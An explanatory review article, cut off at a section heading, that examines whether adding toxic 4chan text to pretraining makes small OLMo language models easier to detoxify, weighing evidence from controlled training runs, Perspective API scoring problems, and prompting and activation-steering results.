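# Does toxic text in pretraining make a language model easier to detoxify? The evidence from controlled training runs

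## What the experiments vary and what they measure

Large language models are trained mostly on web text, some of which is abusive, including insults, threats, slurs and contempt for whole groups of people. Many developers remove this toxic text before training because they assume that a model trained on it will write abuse. But according to a newer argument, training on plenty of toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards. A handful of experiments test this by training nearly identical models on different mixtures of toxic and other text, then applying the same detoxification method to each.

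Training has two parts, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, by far the longer part, a model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a large corpus from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives with text that roughly resembles the corpus. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape the model's behaviour. Here, this includes written instructions and adjustments to the model's internals as well as further training. Detoxification is any post-training method that makes the model's output less toxic.

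### Why developers filter, and the case against it

The strongest argument for filtering is that base models imitate their data. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web documents that they had sorted by toxicity. Before this extra training, a batch of 25 unprompted samples had a 33% chance of containing at least one toxic passage. Training on the non-toxic documents cut the chance to 9%, and training on the toxic ones raised it to 93%. Another argument for filtering is that later repairs may not last. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call post-hoc methods brittle and argue that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them.

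One objection to this is that a model may need some exposure to toxic language in order to avoid it. Meta acted on a version of this view when it left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data. *Llama 2* (2023) gives three reasons: the model would be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, heavy filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups from the corpus, and safety tuning would need fewer examples. A classifier rated only about 0.2% of the English documents as more likely toxic than not. Meta also speculated that keeping the toxic text explained why Llama 2 did no better than its rivals on toxicity benchmarks.

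Experiments support the first of those reasons. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made a model less prone to generate toxicity but also worse at recognising it. Developers of a base model therefore have to trade one ability off against the other. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues point out that few people now use base models directly, so they study the model after detoxification. They hypothesise that, up to some threshold, more toxic text in pretraining makes the base model easier to steer away from toxicity later. This is a much stronger claim than Longpre's, because recognising toxic text and refraining from writing it are different abilities.

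### Adding toxic text or taking it away

Researchers can vary the toxic share of a corpus by adding toxic text or removing it. Li and colleagues hold the amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, constant and add posts from the anonymous forum 4chan until those make up as much as a quarter of the corpus. Other groups score every document with a classifier and drop those above a threshold. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues did this to C4 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

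Each design changes something besides the amount of toxic text. A model trained on extra 4chan posts on top of a fixed amount of clean text has also trained on more text overall. Filtering instead shrinks the corpus, which is a worse problem at strict thresholds. A threshold that discards 78% of a corpus clearly removes a lot of ordinary text along with the abuse, so any change in the model may come from that loss.

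The two designs also disagree about what counts as toxic. When the label comes from the source, every 4chan post counts, including the dull ones. When it comes from a filter, the label inherits the filter's mistakes. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, sort the filters in common use into three kinds:

- Address lists drop pages from blacklisted websites. FineWeb, a large open web corpus, uses one, and so does the pretraining data of Llama 3, the successor to the model that Meta had left unfiltered. Such lists catch pornography but do little about other offensive text.
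- Word lists drop any document that contains a forbidden word. The makers of C4 used this method. It takes no account of context: Arnett and colleagues found one common entry all over a set of historical newspapers, always referring to female dogs or other animals.
- Classifiers score the text itself. The Dolma corpus, behind the open OLMo models, went through two small ones trained to detect hate speech and sexual content.

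Arnett and colleagues also cite findings that blocking pornographic content removes text by LGBTQ+ writers and text in African-American English. C4 has already been filtered with a word list, so the "clean" end of both designs has few swearwords, but it could still contain politely phrased contempt.

### Four ways to detoxify a model

Prompting requires the fewest resources of the methods. The developer puts an instruction before the user's text, asking for respectful and unbiased output, and leaves the model unchanged.

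Steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers first find a direction in the activations that separates toxic from non-toxic text, then shift the activations along it, away from toxicity, each time the model produces a token. Li and colleagues use inference-time intervention (ITI), a version with adjustable strength that shifts activations only at selected attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text.

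Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on example answers that show the behaviour the developer wants. It uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but far less data, and it permanently changes the model's weights.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also changes the weights, but it trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

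### How toxicity becomes a number

To compare models, researchers need prompts that might elicit toxic text and a way to grade the output. Two collections supply most of the prompts. Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from 100,000 sentences of English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They split each sentence in half and used the first half, about a dozen tokens long, as the prompt. Most of the prompts look harmless, but some of those still produce toxic continuations.

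*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, generated with the language model GPT-3. Half are toxic and half are benign. About 98% contain no profanity or slurs, so readers have to understand what a statement means to tell whether it is toxic. The main study uses the dataset both as prompts for generation and as a labelled test of whether a model can recognise toxicity.

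The experiments usually measure toxicity with the Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 for comment moderators. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it will probably make others leave the conversation. According to the service's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Researchers commonly use 0.5 as the threshold for classifying a text as toxic.

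The same scores can yield very different headline figures. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each prompt and reported the average of the highest score (expected maximum toxicity) and the chance that at least one continuation scored above 0.5. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, that chance was 48%. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) sampled one continuation per prompt from the same small GPT-2 and found that about 4.2% scored above 0.5. Changes to Perspective may account for part of the gap, but most of it comes from sampling 25 continuations instead of one. Li and colleagues instead sample 3,000 prompts from each collection and give every model a single toxicity figure from 0 to 100, so their results can be compared with each other but not with those of Gehman or Surana.

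### What the score misses

Perspective's ratings match human judgments fairly well on ordinary text. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents by hand, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. On 100 passages written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%, and the correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The lower figures are the relevant ones because detoxification studies grade machine-written text.

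The errors are also systematic. Jigsaw's own early tests found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, collects similar later findings that it flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses hatred that depends on background knowledge. The service has no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. Hartvigsen and colleagues show both failures on ToxiGen-style sentences, with benign remarks about minorities scoring as hateful and demeaning ones scoring as neutral.

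Every ToxiGen prompt concerns a minority group, so in experiments that use these prompts, a detoxified model could lower its toxicity score by changing the subject or by replacing open insults with polite stereotypes. A lower score is therefore good evidence that a model has stopped using crude language, but weaker evidence that it has stopped expressing contempt.

Researchers disagree about what a given score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability, because Jigsaw calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, a balance found in no real corpus. On that set, a score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only one text in a hundred is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. Scores can still be used to compare two models, because both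 are measured on the same scale, but the size of the gap between them has no natural unit.

Removal studies have a further difficulty when they use Perspective both to filter the corpus and to grade the resulting model. Hartmann and colleagues observe that whatever the tool misclassifies in filtering it will also misclassify in grading, so the error stays hidden. Adding text from a known source such as 4chan avoids the filtering errors but not the grading errors.

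### Whether the measurements can be repeated

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic prompts, compared with 21,744 in the published version. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, so it no longer counted as toxic. Rescoring also affected models and methods unequally. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd in a ranking of 37 solely because of the new scores, and among six detoxification techniques, some improved relative to the others and some worsened. Toxicity scores from different years are therefore not comparable, even when both come from Perspective.

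Nobody will be able to produce new scores after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets as the service's last day. As of early December 2026, the service still runs for people who already have access, but Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. Hartmann and colleagues have released archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but replicating these experiments requires scoring new output from retrained models, which the archive doesn't include.

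Some newer work has moved to other graders. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) rejected Perspective over reproducibility and used Anthropic's Claude Haiku for scoring, although Haiku is also a hosted service that its owner can change or withdraw. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and fixed versions. A replication that followed this advice could test whether the direction of a result holds, but it could not reproduce the original numbers.

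### Three meanings of "easier to detoxify"

A toxicity score alone is also easy to game, since a model that produces only gibberish or silence insults nobody. Researchers therefore track what detoxification costs in language quality, and the main study does so with cross-entropy loss. The model goes through a passage of ordinary web text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

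L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. A lower loss is better. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. Before any detoxification, Li and colleagues' clean model has a loss of 2.60 and so a perplexity of about 13.5, as if it were choosing at each step among 13.5 equally likely tokens. Because the loss is logarithmic, every extra 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10.5%. The loss measures only general fluency, so it doesn't show, for example, whether a steered model can still write sensibly about the groups that ToxiGen covers.

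The claim that one model is "easier to detoxify" than another can mean that the same treatment reduces its toxicity more, that it ends up less toxic after treatment, or that it ends up less toxic for the same loss of language quality. Invented figures show how much these three results can differ. Suppose one model is trained on clean text and another on a mixture that includes toxic text, and researchers steer both.

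| Model | Treatment | Toxicity (0–100) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 40 | 2.60 |
| Clean | medium steering | 20 | 2.70 |
| Clean | strong steering | 12 | 2.90 |
| Exposed | none | 60 | 2.60 |
| Exposed | medium steering | 18 | 2.90 |

Medium steering lowers the exposed model's toxicity by 42 points and the clean model's by 20, though much of that difference arises because the exposed model started out more toxic. The exposed model also ends at a lower toxicity, 18 compared with 20. But medium steering raises its loss to 2.90, and a developer who accepts that loss could steer the clean model harder and reduce its toxicity to 12, so the clean model is less toxic at equal loss.

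Comparing two models at the same "medium" steering strength can be misleading, because the same strength can disturb one model more than the other. To compare them fairly, researchers need to steer each model at a range of strengths, plot toxicity against loss, and check which model is less toxic at the losses a developer would accept. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much fluency the developer is willing to give up.

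## Adding 4chan text to the training of a small OLMo model

The best-known test of whether exposure to toxic text makes detoxification easier is a set of twelve training runs at Harvard. Li and colleagues used OLMo-1B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory. AI2 publishes the model's data, code and checkpoints, so outsiders can retrain it on their own corpus. Li and colleagues trained every copy from scratch, so each copy's only training data was its own mixture.

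Each of the six mixtures contains about 20.1 billion tokens of C4. One contains nothing else, and the other five add enough 4chan posts to bring the nominal toxic share to 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The largest mixture has 25.7 billion tokens. Li and colleagues trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds (the seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights). Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so the full set needed at most about 2,300 chip-hours. That is little compute for pretraining, mainly because the runs were short. According to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B*, the official version was trained on 3 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as the C4-only models here.

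Li and colleagues held the C4 text constant, rather than replacing some of it with 4chan, so that a model couldn't turn out worse only because it was trained on a smaller amount of clean text. They describe the 25% mixture as deliberately exaggerated and advise against using it in practice. They included it so that the best share of 4chan text, if there was one, would fall within the range they tested.

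### The size of the model

The model may be smaller than its name implies. Li and colleagues describe it as having 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and a hidden size of 1,024. (The hidden size is how many numbers represent each token inside the model.) AI2's card lists 16 heads too, but 16 layers and a hidden size of 2,048. The number of parameters, or adjustable weights, grows in proportion to the layers but with the square of the hidden size, so eight extra layers cannot make up for halving the width. For OLMo models of this type the total is

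P = 16nd² + 2Vd

where n is the number of layers, d the hidden size and V the size of the vocabulary table, 50,304 entries. The first term counts the weights in the layers, and the second counts those that turn tokens into numbers and back. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) lists two 16-layer OLMo models, one of width 2,048 with 1,279,787,008 parameters and one of width 1,024 with 371,458,048. The formula reproduces both figures exactly. For 24 layers of width 1,024 it gives about 506 million, or 40% of the size of the usual 1B model.

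This could be a misprint, since the paper calls the model Olmo-1B throughout. The training time doesn't show which size is correct. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the longest run would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations at the full 1.28 billion parameters. Sixteen H100s can do that in 12 hours at roughly 30% of their peak speed, which is an ordinary rate, and a half-sized model would finish sooner. Comparisons among the twelve runs are valid either way if all of them used the same architecture. The size matters more for extending the result to large models, because the starting point might be half a billion parameters rather than one billion.

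### The models before detoxification

Without detoxification, the models become more toxic as the 4chan share rises from 0% to 20%, as the case for filtering predicts. At 10%, the score on ToxiGen prompts is 49.50, compared with 41.40 for the clean model, an increase of about a fifth. The score on RealToxicityPrompts is 46.08, compared with 31.15, an increase of almost a half. The increase is probably smaller on ToxiGen because its prompts already steer the clean model towards contempt for a minority group, whereas many of the web sentences in RealToxicityPrompts are harmless, so the output depends more on the model's own tendencies.

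Fluency drops only slightly. Cross-entropy loss on a sample of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, rises from 2.60 for the clean model to 2.62 for the 10% model, which is about a 2% increase in perplexity. Even this small rise is a little surprising, because the 10% model was trained on all of the clean model's data plus the 4chan posts.

Adding 4chan text also makes the models better at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues showed each model four worked examples, then asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. The correct answer was "yes" if human raters had scored the statement above 2.5. Accuracy rose consistently with the 4chan share, in line with what Longpre and colleagues had found by filtering. Since hardly any ToxiGen statements contain slurs or profanity, the models must have learned more than a list of bad words. The 10% model generates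 more toxic text than the clean one without steering, but less with it.

#### General ability

Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to test whether 4chan text damages the models in other ways. They compared checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) that had been trained on the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, rose to 31.5%, 32.1%, 32.4% and then 32.8% as 4chan's share of the training data increased to 20%, and fell to 31.4% at 25%.

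In the main text, Li and colleagues write that a moderate amount of toxic data can improve general capability, perhaps by adding linguistic variety, but in the appendix they describe the effect on MMLU as minimal. The appendix's interpretation is safer because the scores span only 1.6 percentage points, two seeds per mixture give only a rough idea of how much a score varies by chance, and guessing alone would score 25%. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. AI2 reports 28.3% for OLMo 7B, a much larger model with over 100 times as much training, so the two teams probably posed the questions differently.

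The average score on eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of school science, reading and common sense, is 51% or 52% at every share of 4chan text. The table shows results for three of the six mixtures, along with the score for random guessing and AI2's results for its own model. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Guessing | No 4chan | 10% 4chan | 25% 4chan | AI2's OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
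| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 34.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 52 | 50 | 49 | 58.1 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 58 | 50 | 55 | 60.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 62.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 46.4 |
| PIQA | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 73.7 |
| SciQ | 25 | 79 | 80 | 79 | 88.1 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 58.9 |

The flat scores on ARC-Challenge and Winogrande are weak evidence that 4chan text does no harm, because even the clean model barely beats guessing on them and its scores could hardly fall. HellaSwag, PIQA and SciQ are better evidence, because the models score well above chance and adding 4chan text changes their scores by a point at most. The one large change is on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the 10% model drops from 58% to exactly the score for guessing. The 20% model scores 57%, so the drop looks more like noise than harm from 4chan. Still,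 the 10% mixture, which Li and colleagues recommend for this model, has the lowest average of the six by a small margin.

Training finished models further on the same 4chan posts had mixed side effects. Yannic Kilcher's *GPT-4chan*, a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, clearly beat the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Fortune (2022) noted, and Kilcher admitted, that the gain might only reflect flaws in the test. Yotsuba, which frzr-labs built from the newer Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 48.54 on TruthfulQA, down from Qwen's 56.33. It also lost 1.8 points on MMLU and 8.5 on a set of mathematics problems. Both models were trained on concentrated 4chan text at the end, which may do more damage than mixing the same posts with web text throughout training.

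### What "10% toxic" means

Li and colleagues describe C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic. Both descriptions are inaccurate, which affects how to read the percentages.

The 4chan text comes from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 134.5 million posts in more than 3.3 million threads from the "Politically Incorrect" board (/pol/), dated between June 2016 and November 2019. The collection includes posts that 4chan has since deleted, and it gives toxicity scores from the Perspective API for each post. About 37% of the posts score above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity. By that measure, toxic posts make up about 3.7% of the text in a mixture with 10% 4chan and about 9% in the 25% mixture, assuming that they are as long as the other posts.

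The 37% may well be too low, since a political board with its own slang has plenty of the coded hatred that Perspective tends to miss. But even the corrected figures are high compared with what developers normally face. For example, Meta's classifier flagged 0.2% of the English documents in Llama 2's training data. The smallest share of 4chan text added in these runs, 5%, brings in toxic posts amounting to nearly 2% of the corpus, or roughly nine times as much. The comparison is loose, because Meta used a different classifier and counted documents, not posts. But developers deciding whether to filter a web corpus are usually choosing between a fraction of a percent of toxic text and slightly less, and no run here used between 0% and 5% 4chan text, so the experiment is closer to a test of adding toxic text on purpose.

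C4 contains some toxic text despite its word filter. Welbl and colleagues scored 15% of its documents above 0.2 for toxicity, though that is a low threshold. The clean model's score of 41.40 on ToxiGen also suggests that it had learned how to continue a hateful passage. The runs therefore compare a little toxic text with a lot, since even the 0% mixture contains some. The contrast is probably sharpest for crude language, because C4's filter removed the vocabulary that 4chan brings back.

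It is unclear whether the percentages are shares of the clean text or of the whole mixture. If "25%" means a quarter of the amount of clean text, the largest mixture should hold 20.1 × 1.25 = 25.1 billion tokens. If it means a quarter of the whole mixture, the total should be 20.1 ÷ 0.75 = 26.8 billion. Li and colleagues report 25.7 billion, and rounding does not explain the difference from either figure. Their total implies about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text, equal to 28% of the clean text or 22% of the whole. For the 10% mixture, the two readings give similar amounts of 4chan text, at 2.0 and 2.2 billion tokens. The ambiguity hardly affects the main comparison, but it makes the exact position of any "best" share less certain.

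### What changes along with toxicity

As the share of 4chan text rises, several things besides the amount of abusive text also increase, and any of them might contribute to the results.

#### Topic, slang and form

Posts on /pol/ are mostly about politics and use the board's own slang and layout. They come in threads, where people answer each other by post number, while a typical C4 document is a single web page with one voice. Many threads also revolve around images. frzr-labs left such threads in Yotsuba's training data and suspects that they made its output less coherent, since the training data didn't include the images being discussed. OLMo also takes only text as input, so the same problem would arise for Li and colleagues' models unless the researchers removed those threads.

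This makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned about toxicity or about 4chan. For example, Kilcher suggests in his notes on GPT-4chan that toxic text could be detected by comparing a passage's probability under GPT-4chan and under the original GPT-J, and he reports promising first results. The comparison directly measures how much a passage resembles /pol/. It can also detect toxicity because toxic language and /pol/'s style overlap so heavily in the training data, but it could mistake a friendly post in board slang for abuse.

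Topic could be a confounder for ToxiGen in particular, because hostility towards the minority groups in its statements is common on /pol/. A model trained on billions of tokens from the board has far more discussion of these groups in its training data than the clean model does. This might help it recognise hateful statements about them even if the toxicity of the text had no effect. RealToxicityPrompts covers much more varied web text, so the large rise in toxicity there is harder to explain by topic alone. However, that rise is in the text the model generates, and detection was tested only on ToxiGen.

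#### More training

Because the 4chan posts were added to the C4 text without replacing any of it, the 25% model trained on 28% more tokens than the clean model, and the 10% model on about 10% more. A model is still improving at this early stage of training, so extra text of any kind might help it learn many concepts better, including toxicity.

The MMLU comparison avoids this problem for general knowledge because it uses checkpoints with equal token counts. By that point the 25% model had trained on a fifth to a quarter less C4 than the clean one, and it scored about the same. Li and colleagues don't give a similar comparison for toxicity, before or after detoxification. A tenth more training seems unlikely to produce large differences in toxicity by itself, especially when the loss on ordinary web text got slightly worse. The extra training is a weaker explanation than topic or style, but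 it would have been easy to test by scoring the same checkpoints for toxicity.

#### The missing control

The experiment has no run that adds non-toxic forum posts. Such a run would match the 10% model in total tokens and, roughly, in conversational form. If 2 billion tokens from a well-moderated discussion site made the model just as easy to detoxify, the benefit would come from variety or more training, and a developer could get it without adding toxic text. If those posts made no difference, the evidence that toxicity itself produces the benefit would be much stronger.

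Li and colleagues could have built a closer control from the same dataset, because Papasavva and colleagues published a toxicity score with every post. They could have trained one model on high-scoring posts from /pol/ and another on low-scoring ones, keeping the topics, slang and period nearly the same. About 85 million posts score 0.5 or lower, and they would need to average only about 25 tokens each to fill a 10% mixture. However, selecting single posts would break up the threads, and the low-scoring set would include some coded hatred that Perspective fails to detect. This would make the two models more alike, so a clear difference between them would still be informative, but a null result would be harder to interpret.

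Without either control, the runs still show that adding /pol/ to C4 makes a small model write more toxic text before treatment and recognise toxic statements better, with little loss of general ability as far as such a weak model can show. It is reasonable to attribute the rise in toxic output to the toxicity of the added text, because Gehman and colleagues got the same effect by sorting ordinary web documents by toxicity. The filtering experiments by Longpre and colleagues offer similar support for attributing the better detection to toxicity. Neither study offers such support for the claim that toxic text makes later detoxification easier, so the missing controls matter most for that claim.

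## Detoxifying the OLMo models by prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tried four ways of detoxifying their models: a written instruction, steering, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). The model trained with 10% 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model, but after the same treatment it was always less toxic, on both sets of test prompts. The difference ranged from less than 2 points to about 20 on a 100-point scale, and some of the largest differences came with a greater loss of fluency.

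### How inference-time intervention works

Steering, in the form of inference-time intervention (ITI), produced the lowest toxicity scores of the four methods. Li, Patel and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, developed ITI in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make language models answer questions more truthfully. They had noticed that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of a single attention head in Meta's LLaMA-7B. The probe distinguished true answers from false ones 83% of the time, but the model answered only about 32% of the questions truthfully.

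Detoxification with ITI relies on a similar gap, where a model's activations distinguish toxic from harmless text even though the model still writes toxic text. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers run labelled examples of toxic and non-toxic text through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token of each text.
2. For each head, they train a linear probe to predict the label from that output. They use four fifths of the texts for training and test the probe on the rest.
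3. They select the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues always took the best 30, which is about 8% of the heads in a model with 24 layers of 16.
4. In each selected head, they find the direction that leads from toxic to non-toxic activations, and measure how widely the activations normally vary along it.
5. Each time the model produces a token, they push the output of every selected head along its direction.

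The push in the last step is

x ← x + ασθ

where x is the head's output, θ is the direction (with length 1), σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α is the strength. The 4chan experiment used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). Strong steering therefore moves each selected head twelve standard deviations towards the non-toxic side, far outside the range of its normal output. The push is the same whatever the text is about, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and a developer can even build it into the weights permanently.

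The direction can be the one the probe learned, or it can be found by subtracting the average activation for one class of text from the average for the other. Li, Patel and colleagues compared these methods on LLaMA-7B, using a score that rewards answers for being both true and informative. The difference between averages raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, and the probe's direction raised it to 34.8%. A random direction gave 31.2%, so disturbing the model had almost no benefit in itself. The 4chan experiment has no run with random directions, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from the disturbance alone.

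### Which labels the directions came from

Li and colleagues don't specify which labelled texts they used to find the toxicity directions, but ToxiGen is the most likely source. They used 8,960 human-rated ToxiGen statements to train probes on the attention heads of the clean and 25% models, and they argue that steering should target the heads where those probes are accurate. The other candidate is a collection of labelled comments from Jigsaw, but they used those comments to train probes on whole layers, and ITI needs a probe for each head.

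If the directions did come from ToxiGen, the ToxiGen test favours steering over the other methods, because the directions would separate hateful from benign ToxiGen statements and the model would then have to continue statements of the same kind. Direct overlap between the test prompts and the rated statements is a smaller concern. A random sample of 3,000 prompts from the full dataset would include only about 100 of the 8,960 rated statements, although the overlap could be complete if the researchers drew the prompts from the rated set.

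In the original work on truthfulness, Li, Patel and colleagues found directions using half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. The directions improved multiple-choice accuracy by 3.1 points on TruthfulQA and by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three unrelated sets of questions, so it is reasonable to expect directions from ToxiGen to reduce toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts too. RealToxicityPrompts is the fairer measure of whether steering works in general because it uses ordinary web sentences.

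### Results of prompting and steering

For prompting, Li and colleagues told the models to ensure "all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content" and to keep their writing ethical, inclusive and free of stereotypes. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model under this prompt and at each steering strength. Lower is better in every column, and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts.

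| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

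Prompting gives the simplest comparison, because both models end at the same loss of 2.62. With the prompt, the 10% model is 3 points less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen and 6 points less on RealToxicityPrompts. The prompt nearly halved the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score but had almost no effect on the clean model's. A base model processes the prompt as the opening of a document to continue, so a model trained on plenty of both abusive and polite text may benefit more from a hint about which kind comes next. But the researchers tested only one wording, and another might have worked better on the clean model.

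The models differ most on ToxiGen under weak steering, which cuts the 10% model's score by two thirds and the clean model's by an eighth. The clean model's score falls below 20 only with strong steering, which raises its loss to 2.88, whereas the 10% model's score falls to 16.25 at a loss of 2.65.

The clean model's small improvement is fairly typical for ITI. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied standard ITI at a strength of 5 to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and toxicity fell by 8% to 32% on sentences derived from ToxiGen. The comparison is rough, because their models had already been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned on requests and answers) and they graded the output with a different classifier. Still, it suggests that steering works unusually well on the 10% model, rather than unusually poorly on the clean one.

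#### The U-shaped curve

When Li and colleagues steered the models trained on all six mixtures, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased, but stayed below the clean model's level. This U shape appears at all three steering strengths, so the low point is unlikely to be due to one particular setting.

Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for their main comparison because it had the lowest steered toxicity. Choosing the best of several models and reporting its score on the same test tends to make it look slightly better than it is, but that can hardly explain a gap of 20 points. A bigger limitation is that they plotted the curve only for ToxiGen. On RealToxicityPrompts they report steering results only for the clean and 10% models, so the best share of toxic data could be different there. They also warn that 10% is specific to a small model with little training,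 and that developers should find the right share for their own models by experiment.

### Comparing the models at equal loss

Medium and strong steering reduce fluency more in the 10% model than in the clean model. Weak steering raises the loss by 0.03 in both. Medium steering raises it by 0.12 in the clean model and 0.23 in the 10% model, and strong steering raises it by 0.28 and 0.61, respectively. One possible reason is that steering strength is set in standard deviations, which are measured separately in each model. If the 10% model's activations vary more between toxic and non-toxic text, the same nominal strength shifts them further.

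Models can differ far more than this. Wang and colleagues used their own causal criterion to choose 18 heads in both LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then steered them at a strength of 5. LLaMA's perplexity barely changed, from 13.0 to 13.3, but Mistral's rose from 9.4 to 71.8.

A fair comparison therefore has to be at equal loss. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, recommend a similar approach, in which developers set a limit on the rise in loss and look for the strength that works best within it. The 10% model has a loss of 2.65 under weak steering and 2.85 under medium steering. Nobody measured the clean model at exactly those losses, but linear interpolation, which assumes a straight line between the two nearest settings, gives an estimate. A loss of 2.65 is two ninths of the way from the clean model's weak setting (2.63) to its medium one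 (2.72), so its ToxiGen score there should be about

36.30 − (0.02 / 0.09) × (36.30 − 28.31) ≈ 34.5

The same calculation gives the other estimates for the clean model:

| Loss | ToxiGen, clean (estimated) | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, clean (estimated) | RTP, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model keeps an advantage of 18 points at a loss of 2.65 and 13 points at 2.85. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage is less than 4 points at 2.65 and almost zero at 2.85.

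Even these figures probably overstate the 10% model's advantage slightly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the loss at first rises with the square of the steering strength, and they found the same pattern in eleven real language models. The clean OLMo model fits this pattern closely. Its loss rises by 0.03, 0.12 and 0.28 at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, and an exact square law would give 0.03, 0.12 and 0.27. Toxicity falls more evenly as the strength increases, so between two settings it is lower at a given loss than a straight line would suggest. If the square law holds, the clean model reaches a loss of 2.85 at a strength of about 11.4, where it would score about 21.1 on ToxiGen and 14.4 on RealToxicityPrompts. The ToxiGen gap hardly changes, but the RealToxicityPrompts gap shrinks to a tenth of a point.

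At a loss of 2.88, the clean model does slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts, with a measured score of 13.3 against an interpolated 13.7 for the 10% model. A difference this small means little. The tables have no error bars, but the standard deviations that Wang and colleagues report for ITI on ToxiGen-style sentences range from about 0.5 to 6.6 points when converted to a 100-point scale. If the variation here is similar, even the gap of almost 4 points at a loss of 2.65 could be partly noise.

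#### Strong steering

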